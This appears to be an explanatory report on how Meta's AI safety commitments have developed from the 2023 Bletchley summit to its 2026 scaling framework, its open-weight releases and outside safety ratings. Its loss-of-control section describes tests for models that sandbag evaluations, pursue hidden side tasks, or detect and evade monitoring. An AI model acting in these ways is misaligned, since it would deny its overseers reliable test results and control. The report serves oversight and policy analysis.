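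Nothing in the statement commits a company to hand over a model. It does not specify which models governments would test, when they would test them or what access they would have. The participants expressed only a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The UK government made a firmer promise on its own behalf: its new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced models, would be ready to assess the next generation, including models due for release in 2024. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.)

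Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the outcome sound more definite. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test models before and after release. Many people understandably took this to mean the companies had agreed to give the institute their unreleased models. But Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* called the agreement non-binding and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

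In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have given the UK institute access to a model before release. Four people close to the matter told Politico that Meta and OpenAI, which were both about to release new models, had not given it access. Clegg replied that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

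The Bletchley statement partly supports Clegg. In it, governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for Meta's models would mostly mean the United States. But the governments also planned to share their results, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out that the US and Britain had already agreed to cooperate on testing. The spokesperson's point about regulation was irrelevant because the dispute was over a voluntary promise.

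Early access also matters more for a company that publishes its weights, because tests after the release come too late to affect that decision.

Soon after Politico's report, some commenters on the newsletter doubted that the companies had ever made the commitment they had reportedly broken. Others quoted a press article in which Sunak said that the companies, including Meta, had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to the institute's forerunner. One commenter concluded that there had probably been an informal agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but not any specific written commitment. Elsewhere online, a commenter relayed private claims that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early.

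That last claim came from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, so it does little to clear Meta. Clegg told Politico why Meta should not have to share a model, but he did not say that it had shared one. Most likely, Meta did not give the institute early access. If so, it failed to meet an expectation Sunak had created, but it broke no published promise.

### From Seoul to a written framework

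Meta made a much clearer promise at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Meta among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below its thresholds. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were still voluntary, but Meta had accepted a condition for stopping development that was missing from its 2023 document.

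The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish. Meta released its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, a week before the summit opened.

In the framework, Meta named six catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One was an AI system that could break into a well-protected corporate network without human help. Another was the spread of known weapons to people with little or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta described one or more "threat scenarios", meaning ways in which someone might use a model to bring it about. It then set three levels of risk:

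- **Moderate:** the model would give no significant help with a threat scenario, so Meta could release it.
- **High:** the model would help significantly but would not make the scenario possible. Meta would keep it within a core research team until it had reduced the risk to moderate.
- **Critical:** the scenario would not happen without the model, and Meta could not reduce the risk sufficiently for the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing it.

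The framework filled the largest gaps in the 2023 answer on capability scaling, in which Meta had named no dangers, thresholds or grounds for pausing. Some people who worry about advanced AI welcomed it as a stronger commitment than they had expected from Meta, but critics found several weaknesses.

The levels depended heavily on Meta's own judgement. Meta wrote that the science of testing could not yet support fixed numerical limits, so experts would weigh the evidence and senior staff would approve the result. That left outsiders without the checkable thresholds the UK government had wanted.

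Meta also counted an outcome only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools, and it compared what people could do with its model to what they could do with AI models already available. Meta could therefore conclude that its model added little risk if a rival's was equally dangerous. That reasoning is particularly weak for open weights, because the rival could still restrict or withdraw its model, but Meta could not do so once it had released the weights.

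The rule for stopping also had an exception. If a model appeared to reach the critical level, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it could add new scenarios to the framework and lower the model's rating to high. This makes sense for a model that stays on Meta's computers, but it is riskier if Meta later publishes the weights, because a barrier that exists at release may later disappear while copies of the model remain.

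The framework did not treat loss of control over an AI system as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Meta mentioned deception only because it might make test results unreliable, and automated AI research only because it might make a model more capable of causing the listed harms.

### The framework now in force

Meta replaced this text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. The new version changes the substance as well as the name, though not all the changes go in the same direction.

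| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What makes a model high risk | It gives significant help with a threat scenario | Its deployment could substantially contribute to one |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| What makes a model critical | It uniquely enables a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or its continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
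| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who approves deployment | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

A model can now reach the critical level more easily, because it no longer has to be essential to an attack. The framework also covers more models. The 2025 version was inconsistent about whether it applied to a model that only matched the most advanced ones. The new definition includes any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a listed risk area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

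Meta has also partly closed the loophole about rivals' models. It now asks whether people could bring about an outcome without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer rule out an outcome on the grounds that another company's model already enables it. But Meta still defines an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with a group that can use existing AI models.

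The responses have softened, though less than the labels suggest. In 2025, Meta could already release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, so "Deploy with mitigations" is mostly the old rule in friendlier words. The change at the critical level is more serious, because Meta removed its explicit promises to stop and to pause while it investigated. It now says that it will continue development only if risks are "within acceptable levels", and elsewhere in the framework that safeguards must first bring the risk down to moderate. This implies that Meta would stop if no safeguard worked, which it had promised outright at Seoul.

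#### Loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have major effects on the world. It looks for the failure of two safeguards: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It does not try to predict every disaster that might follow from loss of control.

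Meta tests models in two stages. It first checks for basic abilities, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or deliberately changing performance during a test. A model with any of these abilities goes on to harder tests. Meta might check whether it can do the work of a senior Meta research engineer, or carry out a hidden side task, recognise that a monitoring system is watching and avoid detection. If the results suggest that the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, Meta analyses it further to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

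This is an advance on the 2023 document, which mentioned neither deception nor self-copying. Self-copying is still only partly covered, since Meta lists it among threats that need more research before it can test for them. Some of the limits also look lenient. Meta's example of acceptable results is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second figure is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, as the test's name suggests, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass.

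#### Numbers and open weights

The framework contains other figures that outsiders can use. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges and counts each one it solves within ten attempts as a success. If the success rate is 75% or more in any category, Meta gives the model a provisional rating of "high" and will not deploy it as planned until it has completed harder tests. This rule is close to what the UK government wanted in 2023. For biological weapons, Meta gives the example of a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use common tricks to get round its safeguards.

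A model's refusals offer little protection once someone can retrain it. Meta now promises two tests before it publishes a model's weights. It will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, and it will assess how well its safeguards hold up against people who can retrain the model.

Meta has also improved its reporting. It promises a public report on each frontier model, with test results, known problems and the reasons for deploying it. Meta announced the first of these, for a model called Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta wrote that its protections began with filtering the training data and that automated systems monitored live traffic for unexpected problems. In its 2023 answers, Meta had not mentioned using either measure against dangerous uses. Meta also reported that Muse Spark lacked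 the autonomy needed to pose a risk of loss of control.

### Does Meta still publish its models' weights?

Meta still publishes the weights of some of its models, but no longer by default. It continued to release open Llama models after Bletchley, then kept Muse Spark closed. In August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and offered developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that more open models would follow soon. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights.

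Meta's next large release, Muse Spark Open, came on 15 October. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, and said that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of Meta's risk framework.

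Meta could not have made that last claim in 2023, because it had no thresholds to meet. The claim is still Meta's own assessment, so the evidence behind it matters. Meta's framework requires an updated report when a model moves from closed to open release. Meta also let people use other Muse Spark models before it published the weights of one. It may have had commercial reasons for this order, but the order resembles the UK government's advice to take reversible steps first.

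Meta's public case for openness has changed too. In 2023 it argued mainly that outsiders would find and fix flaws faster. In an essay published with Muse Glimmer, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Concentrated power is a serious concern, and closed models do little to address it. But neither argument helps anyone decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

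### How have outsiders rated Meta since?

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* gave Meta a D+, or 1.32 on a scale that runs to 4.3. This put it fourth of nine companies, well behind Google DeepMind, which came third with 2.01. Anthropic came first with only a C+. Meta did best on its safety framework, with a C-, and failed on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

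The reviewers praised Meta's analysis of possible threats. They counted its loss-of-control provisions among the industry's constructive attempts, but judged those attempts "entirely inadequate" overall. They also criticized Meta for backing away from pauses, not disclosing thresholds, and giving its board no power over deployment. The complaint about thresholds is too sweeping because Meta does give figures for hacking and refusals, though it presents several of its figures only as examples and can revise them.

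Meta's safety ratings started low and have risen. In December 2024 it came last of six companies with an F (0.65), according to a table reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it a D (1.06) in July 2025. SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage AI risks, scored Meta at 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. The ratings improved after Meta published its first framework, which probably explains part of the rise. Meta also moved from sixth place to fourth in 2026, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

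These ratings all assess Meta as a company, not its October 2023 document. In the 2026 index, for example, Meta received a D- for current harms, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Its governance grade was lower because it had enforced an agreement barring someone from criticising the company.

The Future of Life Institute also urged Meta to set up audits of its framework. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Meta and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).
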